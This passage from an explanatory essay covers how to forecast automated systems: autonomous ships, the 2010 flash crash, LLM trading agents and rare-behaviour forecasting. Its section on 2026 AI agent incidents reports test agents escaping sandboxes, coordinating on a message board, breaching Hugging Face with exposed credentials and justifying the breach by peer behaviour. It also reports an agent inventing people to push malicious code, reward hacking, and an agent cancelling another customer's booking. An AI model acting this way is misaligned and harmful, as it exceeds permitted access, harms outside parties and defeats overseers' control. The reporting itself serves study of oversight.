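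A human master, who may be ashore, remains responsible at all times. Different masters may take charge during a voyage, but only one at a time. The override for the navigation system must be simple, immediate and independent of that system. People who take over also need enough time and information to understand the situation, which is hard to provide if the software alerts them when another ship is a mile away.

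The code took effect on 1 July 2026, but it is not mandatory. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) sets out the steps towards a binding version:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | The committee works on a framework for collecting experience with the voluntary code |
| 2028 | Drafting of the mandatory code |
| By 1 July 2030 | Expected adoption |
| 1 January 2032 | Expected entry into force |

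Several delegations called this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force, according to the committee's report. The committee kept the 2030 target for adoption but acknowledged that it might have to revisit that date. Until a binding version applies, governments can decide how far to use the code, and the COLREGs remain the shared rules that crews use to predict each other's actions.

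### Whether an uncrewed ship should identify itself

Porathe argues that a ship under software control should identify itself, for example with a purple light at the masthead and an "A" beside its symbol on other ships' displays. If sailors knew that such ships always followed the COLREGs, they could learn to predict them, whereas with a crewed ship they have to allow for misunderstandings and violations. The software may also detect conflicts earlier than a person would and turn to avoid one that is still hours away. A light showing that a machine was steering would make the turn less puzzling to an officer nearby. The COLREGs already require special lights for vessels that are fishing or cannot manoeuvre normally, because others need to know what to expect of them.

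The case against a signal is that an autonomous ship should behave like any other, so other crews should not need to know whether a person is steering. The Nautical Institute (2018) insisted that all vessels, autonomous or not, must comply with the COLREGs. CHIRP, a British programme for confidential incident reports, advises crews to treat autonomous vessels as they would any other and not to pass closer to them just because they are small. Neither statement rules out a light, but a light could encourage crews to treat autonomous vessels differently. If crews learned that ships with purple lights always gave way, some might stop giving way themselves, as pedestrians might with robotaxis. The IMO code's chapter on navigation does not require a special light.

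Porathe concedes that a light would not make a ship fully predictable, because the ship's sensors might register fog differently from a sailor's eyes. A light also would not have helped the pilot of the Adarte, who knew which ship he was looking at but not where it was going. To make a ship's course clear to others, Porathe proposes that ships broadcast the next part of their planned route. In a simulator study of the Humber Estuary, 11 professionals, including bridge officers, pilots and traffic controllers, responded positively to seeing other ships' intended routes. New rules that the IMO expects to take effect in 2028 will let ships use a radio system that carries more data than AIS, which could make such exchanges easier. Large ships would benefit first, since a kayaker in YARA Birkeland's path has no screen to show the ship's route.

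## Trading algorithms and the market crash of 6 May 2010

Traders on an electronic exchange cannot predict each other from shared published rules, as ships' officers can, because orders are anonymous and the firms that place them keep their programs' rules secret. On 6 May 2010, programs that were following their owners' instructions took part in a collapse of US share prices that nobody had forecast. *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010), by CME Group, which runs the main US futures exchanges, puts the Dow Jones index of leading shares about 1,010 points, or 9%, down on the day at its low. The index then rebounded almost as fast as it had fallen.

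### From 2:32 to 3:08 p.m.

Staff of two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the afternoon in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The fall began in the E-mini, a futures contract worth $50 times the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Prices were already weak because of the Greek debt crisis. To protect the shares it owned against a further fall, a mutual fund company used a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

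The company took about 20 minutes to sell the contracts on 6 May. On an earlier occasion, when it used human traders and programs that took account of price and time, it had taken more than five hours to sell as many.

Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell many times a second and seldom hold much for long. The times below are New York times:

| Time | Event |
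|---|---|
| 2:00 | The E-mini trades at about 1,142 points. |
| 2:32 | The program starts to sell. |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 contracts to reduce what they hold, and the price falls by about 3%. |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts, mostly with one another, but add only about 200 to their holdings. |
| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remain, under 1% of the morning's level. The price reaches 1,056, and the exchange halts trading. |
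| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes at 1,056.75. |
| 2:47:54 | Shares in the consulting firm Accenture trade at one cent. |
| 2:48 | The E-mini is back at about 1,097. |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its level before the drop, and most shares have recovered. |

In *Statement of Craig S. Donohue* (2010), CME's chief executive reported that just before the halt, the price dropped 12.75 points in about half a second on sales of only 1,100 contracts. The last 6 points took 5 milliseconds and came from stop orders, which are instructions to sell automatically once the price falls to a set level. Each sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next one. CME's software paused the market for five seconds to stop this chain of sales. Traders could still enter and cancel orders during the pause, and buyers returned.

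Individual shares had no such pause, and many kept falling while the futures recovered. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. The program had sold about 35,000 futures contracts by 2:45 and kept selling during the futures' recovery.

### How resale speeded up the selling

The program's designers treated trading volume as a sign of how much the market could absorb. That usually works, because many trades usually mean many buyers. But if one high-frequency trader buys a contract and resells it to another, who resells it again, the volume rises with each trade even though no one has bought the contract to keep. The program then sells faster in response to trades that its own sales set off.

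Suppose that other people trade 10,000 contracts a minute, and that high-frequency traders resell each contract the program sells k times within the minute. If V is the volume in one minute, the volume in the next is

V_next = 10,000 + 0.09 × (1 + k) × V.

The program starts after a minute with a volume of 10,000, so it first sells 900 contracts. If nobody resells them, the next minute's volume is 10,900, and the program sells 981. If traders resell each contract 5 times, the volume is 15,400 and the program sells 1,386. These are its sales per minute:

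| Minute | No resale | 5 resales | 12 resales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 981 | 1,386 | 1,953 |
| 3 | 988 | 1,648 | 3,185 |
| 4 | 989 | 1,790 | 4,626 |
| 5 | 989 | 1,867 | 6,313 |

With 5 resales, the rate levels off at about 1,960 a minute, roughly double the rate without resale. With 12, it keeps growing until the program has nothing left to sell. The threshold is about 10 resales, where 0.09 × (1 + k) reaches 1. To predict which would happen, someone who had read the program's instruction would still need to know k, which depends on other firms' programs.

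The example leaves out the price. In a real market, a falling price may attract bargain hunters, whose buying slows the fall, or it may scare off the firms that usually stand ready to buy. On 6 May, buy orders disappeared as trading volume rose, and the joint report warned that high volume is not a reliable sign that a market can absorb large sales.

CME's figures fit the mechanism. Traders exchanged 73,880 E-minis in the five minutes from 2:30 and 247,653 in the five minutes from 2:40, so the program's 9% target rose from about 1,330 contracts a minute to 4,460 while the price was falling. The program seems to have lagged behind this target, since the 35,000 contracts it sold from 2:32 to 2:45 were nearer 8% of the volume. The totals do not distinguish resale from extra trading by worried investors, so they do not show how strong the feedback was.

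CME defended the sale of 75,000 contracts as a legitimate hedge. The sale was only 1.3% of the 5.7 million contracts traded that day, but much of that volume was contracts passing quickly between firms. The sale is better compared with the far smaller number of contracts that buyers were willing to keep.

### Did the fast traders change their behaviour?

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) uses CFTC data that identify the account behind every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May. More than 15,000 accounts traded. The researchers picked out those that bought and sold all day while holding only small positions, and classed the 16 most active as High Frequency Traders and the rest, about 190 on an average day, as Market Makers. They based these groups on trading in the three days before the crash, so an account's behaviour during the crash could not affect its group. The joint report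 drew on an early version of the study, so the two are not independent.

The researchers compared each group's purchases with price changes, second by second. On the three earlier days, High Frequency Traders tended to buy when the price rose and sell when it fell, in the same second and over the next few. During the fall on 6 May, this pattern did not change significantly except at one time lag, but the Market Makers' pattern did change.

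A forecaster with a good statistical model of the fastest traders could therefore have predicted how they would respond on 6 May without foreseeing the crash, because the sale they faced was unusually large. The fastest traders as a group never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the Market Makers never held more than 1,500. In the minutes before the crash, long-term sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. Other traders bought most of the excess, and many of them were probably also selling the matching shares, which carried the fall into the stock market.

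The evidence that behaviour stayed the same has limits. The fall lasted only 808 seconds, and an average over that time could hide a change in the last few seconds. The data contain only completed trades, so they cannot show whether a firm withdrew its offers to buy. The High Frequency Traders' share of volume did drop, from 34% to 29%.

Unchanged behaviour can also do more harm in new circumstances. On the earlier days, High Frequency Traders accounted for 34% of the trades in which someone sold at once to the best available bid, but for 55% of the last 100 contracts sold that way before the price moved down. This habit costs slower traders a little money when plenty of other buy orders are waiting, but it can speed up a fall when few are left. In an earlier version of the paper, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded that these traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse.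 CME Group argued that they may have supported prices, because the most active firms' buying and selling roughly balanced between 2:30 and 3:00. A rough balance over that half hour is compatible with their having sold 2,000 contracts at the worst moment.

### Fragmented markets and false orders

CME blamed the structure of the stock market. E-minis trade on one exchange, while US shares trade on many, which in 2010 had different rules for emergencies. According to Donohue, when the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in a falling share, orders went to other venues with fewer buyers and no such protection.

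This account explains why some shares kept falling after the futures had recovered. Less than two minutes after the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in Accenture, its shares fell to one cent, and Procter & Gamble's low also came after the slowdown. 3M's shares do not fit the account, because by CME's own times they reached their low almost five minutes before New York intervened. Fragmentation also cannot explain why the E-mini fell first. CME had an interest in placing the fault outside its own market.

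In 2015, US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing. A spoofer places orders that he means to cancel, so that others misjudge how much is for sale. The authorities alleged that Sarao's program kept up to $200 million of such sell orders in the E-mini market that day, between a fifth and nearly a third of all sell orders. In 2016 he pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement.

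Spoofing could have made other programs expect lower prices, and it helps explain why the market was fragile. But Sarao used similar methods on many other days without a crash, and he had switched the program off by about 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin reanalysed the crash in 2016 and judged it highly unlikely that his orders caused it, or that he could have foreseen it as a result of them. His case is better evidence of how little observers could see. CME reviewed more than 3 million system messages from the hour of the crash, and in June 2010 Donohue reported that it had so far found no evidence of improper trading.

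The accounts are compatible, since each covers a different part of the afternoon. The large sale and the reselling that followed best explain the fall in futures, while market fragmentation best explains the absurd prices of some shares. None of these accounts provided a warning at the time. The economists Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara later reported that a measure of one-sided trading had been abnormally high for hours before the crash. Andersen and Bondarenko disputed its value as a forecast because they found that it peaked only after the crash.

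### Limits that need no forecast

Exchanges already had several safeguards, and most of them did nothing that afternoon:

| Safeguard | Rule in May 2010 | Effect on 6 May |
|---|---|---|
| Order-size cap | CME rejected single E-mini orders above 2,000 contracts | None, because the program spread its sales over many orders |
| Price band | CME rejected orders to sell at more than 12 points below the last price | Did not prevent a fall made up of many small steps |
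| Short pause | CME stopped trading for 5 seconds if stop orders would move the price more than 6 points | Ended the fall in futures |
| Market-wide halt | At that time of day, the Dow had to fall by 20% | None, because the Dow fell by just under 10% |

The order-size cap and the price band are meant to catch typing errors, and the program made none. The short pause worked even though its designers had not foreseen this sale, because price movements trigger it, whatever their cause.

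Regulators took the same approach. In May 2010, while still investigating the crash, the SEC told Congress that it was preparing trading pauses for individual shares. The first took effect in June, more than three months before the joint report. They stopped trading in an S&P 500 share on every exchange for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. In 2013 a system called Limit Up-Limit Down began to replace them. It forbids trades outside a moving band, normally 5% either side of the recent average price for shares in large companies, and pauses trading if the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds. Shares in a large company can no longer fall to one cent within seconds. The market-wide halt now starts when the S&P 500 falls by 7%, which would have stopped trading on 6 May.

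These limits let an investor predict how far a price can move in a given time without predicting what any program will do. They still depend on a model of behaviour, since a pause helps only if buyers return during it. Traders may also sell sooner if they fear that a halt will stop them from selling.

Donohue warned in June 2010 that pausing trading in single shares could disrupt trading in products based on an index, whose value is hard to calculate when some of its shares are not trading. This forecast proved largely correct on 24 August 2015, when exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 shares and funds, and many index funds fell much further than the shares they held.

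Other rules are meant to catch faulty programs before they trade. Since 2011, US brokers have had to check orders automatically before sending them to an exchange. European rules in force since 2018 require firms to test trading algorithms before use, stress-test their systems at twice the highest volume of the previous six months, and be able to cancel all their orders at once.

Such a test does try to predict behaviour, but only that of one firm's program. The program of 6 May followed its instructions and might well have passed. A test on recorded prices, like one on recorded road traffic, would have missed the feedback, because the traders in a recording cannot react to a new program by reselling what it sells them. To find the feedback, a tester would need a simulated market that included high-frequency traders and a realistic estimate of how often they resell.

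### Traders that run on language models

The trading program of 2010 followed a rule that can be stated in one sentence. A trading agent based on a language model reads prices and news to decide what to do, and no written rule specifies how it will respond to a given headline. Robinhood, a US brokerage, reported more than 150,000 accounts with such agents by September 2026, according to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026). The survey *Agentic Trading* (2026) calls flash crashes caused by interactions between trading agents "mechanistically plausible", which is a weaker claim than saying one has been observed.

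Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested whether such traders make the same mistakes. They gave seven language models 64 market situations and removed the part of each model's orders that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. If N traders have leftover orders with variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

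(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

The first term shrinks as more traders join, because independent errors cancel out, but the second does not depend on N. In the experiment, σ² was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010, so ρ was about 0.48. For 100 traders, the variance would be about 0.0002 if their errors were independent and about 0.0101 with the measured correlation, nearly 50 times as much. Robotaxi fleets have a similar weakness, since one shared condition can stop a whole fleet.

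Pairs of models with higher scores on general ability tests had more strongly correlated errors, whether or not the same company made both models. The statistics treat the 21 pairs as independent observations, but each model appears in six of them, so the evidence is weaker than it looks.

The researchers then put one model at a time into a simulated market, alongside traders who bought and sold at random. The asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. The more of the random traders they replaced with the model, the more closely the price followed the true value. The joint result was fairly easy to predict, because the researchers could rank the three models by the error that remained in the price using only how strongly each one traded on a given mispricing.

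That changed when every trader received the same eight comments each round, all claiming the stated value was 25% to 30% too high. When only language models traded, the average error in the price was five to seven times the baseline, and just 42% of one model's orders moved the price towards the true value. Tests of a model's response to accurate information would not have predicted this. But the comments also told the traders to use the lower value, so the experiment partly measured how readily they follow instructions.

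The simulation also moved the price in fixed proportion to the balance of orders, so buyers could not disappear as they did in 2010. Other simulators, such as *CrashGym* (2026), include a full order book. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (2026), a survey, describes simulated order books in which a program learned to trade by trial and error. When the program sold aggressively and, like the mutual fund's program in 2010, ignored how many orders were waiting, prices stayed distorted and buy orders were slow to return.

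Wang and Saxena studied a situation closer to the events of 2010. They recorded how three language models traded a single holding, then simulated a market with hundreds of agents that decided in the same way. In runs where no one tried to mislead the agents, 400 of them selling as prices fell deepened a crash the size of the 2010 one from 9.2% to 17.3%. In other runs, the agents read one false headline. With 400 agents, the market crashed every time because each agent sold its whole holding in a single order at almost the same moment.

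Limit Up-Limit Down did not pause trading in any of 300 runs with the false headline. Two other controls removed both effects: an automatic freeze on orders that does not wait for the language model to respond, and fixed loss limits enforced outside the language model. Both worked across 15 variations of the simulation, though all of these used the researchers' own market model. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 published designs for trading agents and found none that described such a freeze. The code that came with seven of the designs did not enforce a loss limit outside the language model.

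## AI agents on computer networks in 2026

An AI agent can write and run its own software, so it can do almost anything the network allows. That leaves more to predict than with a trading program, which can only place and cancel orders. In July 2026, without being told to, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, whose platform developers use to share AI models and datasets.

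OpenAI's technical report appeared on 26 August, as did the results of an outside inquiry, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three investigators worked for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI systems. They spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment, and agreed to let the company remove confidential details before publication.

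### What the testers expected

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can attack software. In each task, an agent must use one specified weakness in a program to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, that proves it succeeded. OpenAI wanted to measure the limit of its models' ability, so it switched off the filters that block dangerous requests in its products and gave some agents enough computing time to run for days.

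The testers expected each agent to work alone in an isolated environment without internet access. The test also depended on the tasks being solvable in the intended way, but ExploitGym's developers had warned that many were not. According to Wijk and colleagues, the developers estimated that 30% to 40% of the programs could not be attacked through the specified weakness. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, or 22%. If both figures are right, models had "solved" at least 70 impossible tasks, presumably by routes the testers did not intend.

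### From 7 to 13 July

| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests after a security investigation and begins to launch tens of thousands of agents. |
| 8 July | Some agents reach the internet. In the evening, an agent with an impossible task leaves a request for help on a shared internal service. Three hours later, 53 agents have posted 1,188 messages there. |
| 9 July | One agent starts to assign work to hundreds of others. |
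| 10 July | An agent finds Hugging Face login credentials that people had left exposed online, and posts them. |
| 11 July, early morning | An agent extracts confidential data from a Hugging Face server. Hundreds of others switch to the attack. |
| 11 July, about 16:00 | An agent gains deeper access, and most messages on the board now concern Hugging Face. |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | A large share of the agents stop at the same moment, for reasons the investigators could not establish. |
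| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents. |

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack. Roughly 95% were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

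Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly looking for clues about how the test was scored. Within hours of the first message, the agents worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But in their written reasoning, they assumed that the scoring software would read the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and received full marks.

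The attack therefore resulted from the agents' mistaken assumptions about the scoring, which they had taken from the published paper on ExploitGym. A tester who knew how the scoring worked would have seen no reason for the agents to go to such lengths. To predict the attack, the tester would have needed to know what the agents would assume.

The two reports differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes the agents as trying to steal solutions. The outside investigators used software to classify 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified about 60 as mainly seeking information on the scoring and about 30 as mainly seeking solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely.

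### How the agents' messages shaped the attack

The message board let hundreds of agents use what one agent had discovered. About 20% of the agents on the board were involved with Hugging Face before one of them confirmed a way to read data from its servers. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part in it.

The agents also divided the work. Some acted as coordinators, and one of them sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task but would give the other agents useful information. An agent working alone would have had no reason to run one and no way to use the result.

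Messages from other agents occasionally stopped an agent from acting. One agent considered emailing a real researcher to ask for access to a dataset and asked the board for consent. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the email was never sent. More often, agents used the others' behaviour to justify their own. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, but none did.

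Because most of the agents were copies of one model, they also tended to produce the same ideas. Two of them set up personal mailboxes on the board about five hours apart, apparently without the second copying the first. Cars that run the same software can likewise share faults, although they do not pass them to one another by message.

This evidence is observational, since nobody ran the same agents without a message board for comparison. Nearly all the transcripts came from agents that had used the board. There were about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. It made errors that they caught late, and because copies of it had taken part in the attack, they could not rule out that it misled them. The counts of agents and messages are more reliable than the findings about motives, because the investigators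 could trace messages to the agents that wrote them.

### What OpenAI could have known beforehand

The agents had been doing similar things for two months. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach and left a note asking other agents for it. The next day, others began to find such notes and write their own. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet, and around that time an OpenAI team noticed the messages and the forbidden access. In two separate cases that month, agents used Hugging Face credentials they had found exposed online.

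On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the shared service as a message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 4 July, the agents' traffic made the service fail, and investigators found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI replaced the service, which erased the messages, and blocked the weaknesses it had found. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board the next day.

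Knowledge of these episodes was scattered across the company. Someone with all of OpenAI's records on 7 July could have forecast with some confidence that the agents would try to communicate and reach the internet again, and might even have named Hugging Face as a likely target. But the leaders in charge of incident response did not know how significant the message board was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. However, none of the earlier episodes involved hundreds of agents converging on one outside company.

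The records from the research model's training contained other evidence that nobody had extracted. When OpenAI went back through them, it found that agents had probed forbidden parts of their environment more often as training went on. The more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had also increased. In some cases the training had rewarded this behaviour because the agent completed its task.

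The strongest predictor was whether an agent's task could be solved. The 198 unsolved tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

Agents allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to use the board. A tester could have measured both effects before July by comparing agents on solved and unsolved tasks in a small, closely watched trial.

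OpenAI reports that its current monitoring, in which software reads the agents' reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Like Uber's rerun of the Tempe crash, this test used a case that the engineers had already studied. OpenAI also reports that, in preliminary experiments, its models attacked infrastructure outside the task less than a hundredth as often when run with the instructions and software used in its coding product. Those experiments used ExploitGym tasks rather than customers' work.

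### The UK institute's 122 runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models for dangerous abilities before and after release, had a similar experience later in July. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes an experiment that compared two simulated computer networks, one established and one new. In each of 122 runs, an agent based on one of seven models had to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data.

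AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had the developers' safety filters switched off. It did not tell the agents to leave real people and organisations alone, because it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed such an instruction.

In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within about an hour. They found no evidence of harm.

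The share of runs with an unsanctioned action was 10/122, or 8.2%. The Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion based on a small count, shows how uncertain that share is. For a share p of n runs, it is

[ p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. This gives 4.5% to 14.4%. AISI published enough detail to work out the shares for separate models as well:

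| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

The overall figure depends on which models AISI chose to run. If all 122 runs had used Mythos 5 and its rate had stayed the same, about 26 would be expected to contain an unsanctioned action. Of the 79 runs that used other models, 1 contained an unsanctioned action (1.3%).

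The interval is also too narrow, because the formula assumes independent runs. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to a single sustained effort by one agent.

These percentages are not rates for ordinary use, where customers' agents normally have their safety filters on and are rarely asked to carry out a difficult attack on a computer network. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed without going beyond the task. AISI has not established how far the agents treated the scenario as fictional, which is a problem for any test of a model that can recognise tests. It says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

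### From one agent to many

Most safety tests examine one agent at a time, so they can greatly underestimate how many agents would escape if they could communicate. In an example with invented numbers, a company runs 1,000 agents. Each has a 0.1% chance of finding a way out of its environment, and 90% of them would use a way out if another agent told them about it. If the agents are isolated, the company should expect one escape. If they can exchange messages, there is about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that at least one finds a way out, in which case about 900 will use it.

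A tester who ran 100 agents separately would see no escape about 90% of the time. The zero-failure bound would then be 3%, or 30 escapes among 1,000 agents, which is far too low for the connected group. The tester would not have measured how agents respond to each other's messages, but could do so by showing each agent a message that appears to come from another. Such tests would make groups more predictable, but they can only use messages that someone thought to write, whereas by 11 July the agents at OpenAI were reading the results of three days of joint work.

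Controlled experiments confirm that groups of agents can behave in ways their members do not when alone. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had groups of 24 to 200 language-model agents play a naming game in which pairs picked names from the same list and scored if they matched. Each agent could see only its own recent rounds, yet whole groups settled on a single name. Some names won more often than others even when agents with no history had shown no preference between them. Testing agents individually would therefore have missed the group's bias.

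*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four arrangements of multiple agents, across 180 combinations of model, task and arrangement. On financial analysis, which agents could split into parts, a group with a central coordinator did about 81% better than one agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of group did 39% to 70% worse than one agent. A statistical model based on measurements of how the agents coordinated explained only about half of the variation in performance, but it identified the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations held back for testing. This suggests that some group behaviour can be forecast, at least success on a set task. The study did not measure unsanctioned actions.

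Satya Nitta, chief executive of Emergence, a company that develops AI agents, told Mishra in an interview for the business publication Verdict that simulated societies of agents had diverged sharply depending on the model behind them. Emergence gave each society the same starting conditions, rules, roles, tools and resources. Nitta also said that small differences grew over time. If so, two societies built on the same model might diverge too, and only repeated runs of each model could separate its effect from chance. He did not give the number of runs in the interview. He acknowledged that the research was at an early stage and that the model was not the only factor. Emergence sells the remedy he recommends, which is to constrain agents with formal verification, so the finding needs to be replicated by someone without that commercial interest.

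### Were the incidents foreseeable?

AISI called the behaviour in its runs "possible, sustained, and new" and said it had not anticipated the extent or severity. The security expert Bruce Schneier, who also considers these events important, calls such behaviour "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), after the spirit that grants a wish in a way the wisher did not want. He told the Turkish news agency Anadolu that people had at first suspected a marketing gimmick at OpenAI, but that similar cases had since appeared elsewhere. Anthropic disclosed three cases in its own tests, and Meta disclosed that one of its models had breached another company's systems during a test by an outside firm.

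In the same article, the computer scientist John Thickstun of Cornell University warned against treating every such case as evidence of "rogue AI". He said the systems in these incidents were pursuing their assigned goals in ways their operators did not intend. He also argued that companies such as OpenAI have an interest in exaggerating what their systems can do, because exaggeration attracts investment and influences regulation.

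Commercial interest may affect how OpenAI describes the attack, but the attack did happen. Hugging Face reported the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, and AISI does not share OpenAI's commercial interest because it does not sell models.

A stronger argument that this behaviour is not new is that the tests encouraged it. Developers have known for at least a decade that AI systems find ways to score well without doing the task as intended, which they call reward hacking. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, drawing on an article in Fortune, reports that an analysis by Brad Knox of the University of Texas and two co-authors found that an agent in OpenAI's July test received the same failing score whether it admitted failure or the scorer caught it cheating.

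Suppose such scoring gives 1 for success and 0 for both honest failure and detected cheating. An agent that cannot solve its task, but has a 10% chance of cheating undetected, has an expected score of 0.1 if it cheats and 0 if it is honest. A penalty of just over 0.11 for detected cheating would make honesty the better choice, since 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 0.11 is about zero. The July agents were being tested rather than trained, so their scores did not reward them directly. The calculation still matters because training had already rewarded similar shortcuts.

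Faulty tasks do not explain all of this behaviour, since AISI reports that some of its agents acted this way even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge as intended. The incidents all arose in security tests, often with safeguards reduced, so their spread across several companies is weaker evidence of a general property of the models than it seems. A case outside such tests would be more informative. Anadolu describes one in which an agent reportedly hacked a booking system and cancelled another customer's place after an Australian man asked it to get him into a full Pilates class. This is a single reported case, without a published investigation like the one at OpenAI.

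The evidence suggests that testers could have foreseen that persistent agents with impossible tasks would look for forbidden routes, and those at OpenAI had records of agents doing so. Nobody has shown that testers could have foreseen the scale of the cooperation or the particular actions. AISI made a forecasting error, but this does not prove that forecasting was impossible. It says that it had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as the models improved.

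Even explaining the attack afterwards took time. In late July, Fortune (2026) suggested that the agents might not have considered their actions cheating. A month later, Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had often recognised in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. By September, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* said that the company had at first seen the attack mainly as a security problem, but had come to see it as a case of models using unacceptable strategies on hard tasks.

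### After the summer

OpenAI tightened its controls, but on 20 September another agent left its test environment during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. California's attorney general included this episode in a lawsuit against OpenAI on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state alleges that OpenAI detected the agent within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours before reviewers stepped in. If so, the monitoring worked but the response was too slow.

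The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, while it had publicly reported 27 cases. No court had tested these claims when the suit was filed, and the higher figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. If the higher figure is right, outsiders who relied on public reports knew of about a third of the cases. To calculate a rate from either number, they would also need to know how many agents OpenAI had run and under what conditions.

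## Forecasting rare behaviour before a model is released

Before releasing a language model, a developer has to estimate how often it will do harm in ordinary use, including in ways that never came up in testing. If testers try 1,000 prompts and see no harmful answer, the true rate could still be 0.3% by the zero-failure bound, or 3,000 harmful answers in a million uses. People send language models billions of prompts a day, so researchers have looked for ways to learn more from each test.

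### Near misses in a clean test

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a refusal today may get a harmful answer on the thousandth attempt. Two prompts can both pass a single test although one is a hundred times as likely as the other to produce harm. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this likelihood the prompt's elicitation probability and use it to forecast behaviour that no test has yet produced. Their method has four steps:

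1. Collect a few hundred or a few thousand prompts of the kind expected in use.
2. Estimate each prompt's elicitation probability. Testers can draw many answers and count the harmful ones, or read off the probability that the model gives to one particular harmful sentence. Reading it off is much cheaper but misses the same information in other words.
3. Take the ten highest values and fit a straight line to them on a suitable scale.
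4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in use.

The third step relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, such as the highest flood in a century. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws approximately follows one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p, and assume that the highest scores belong to the Gumbel family. The share of prompts with a score above ψ then falls exponentially in the upper tail:

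ln(share above ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative.

Among n prompts, the highest score is typically close to the one that a share of 1/n exceeds. Setting the share to 1/n gives

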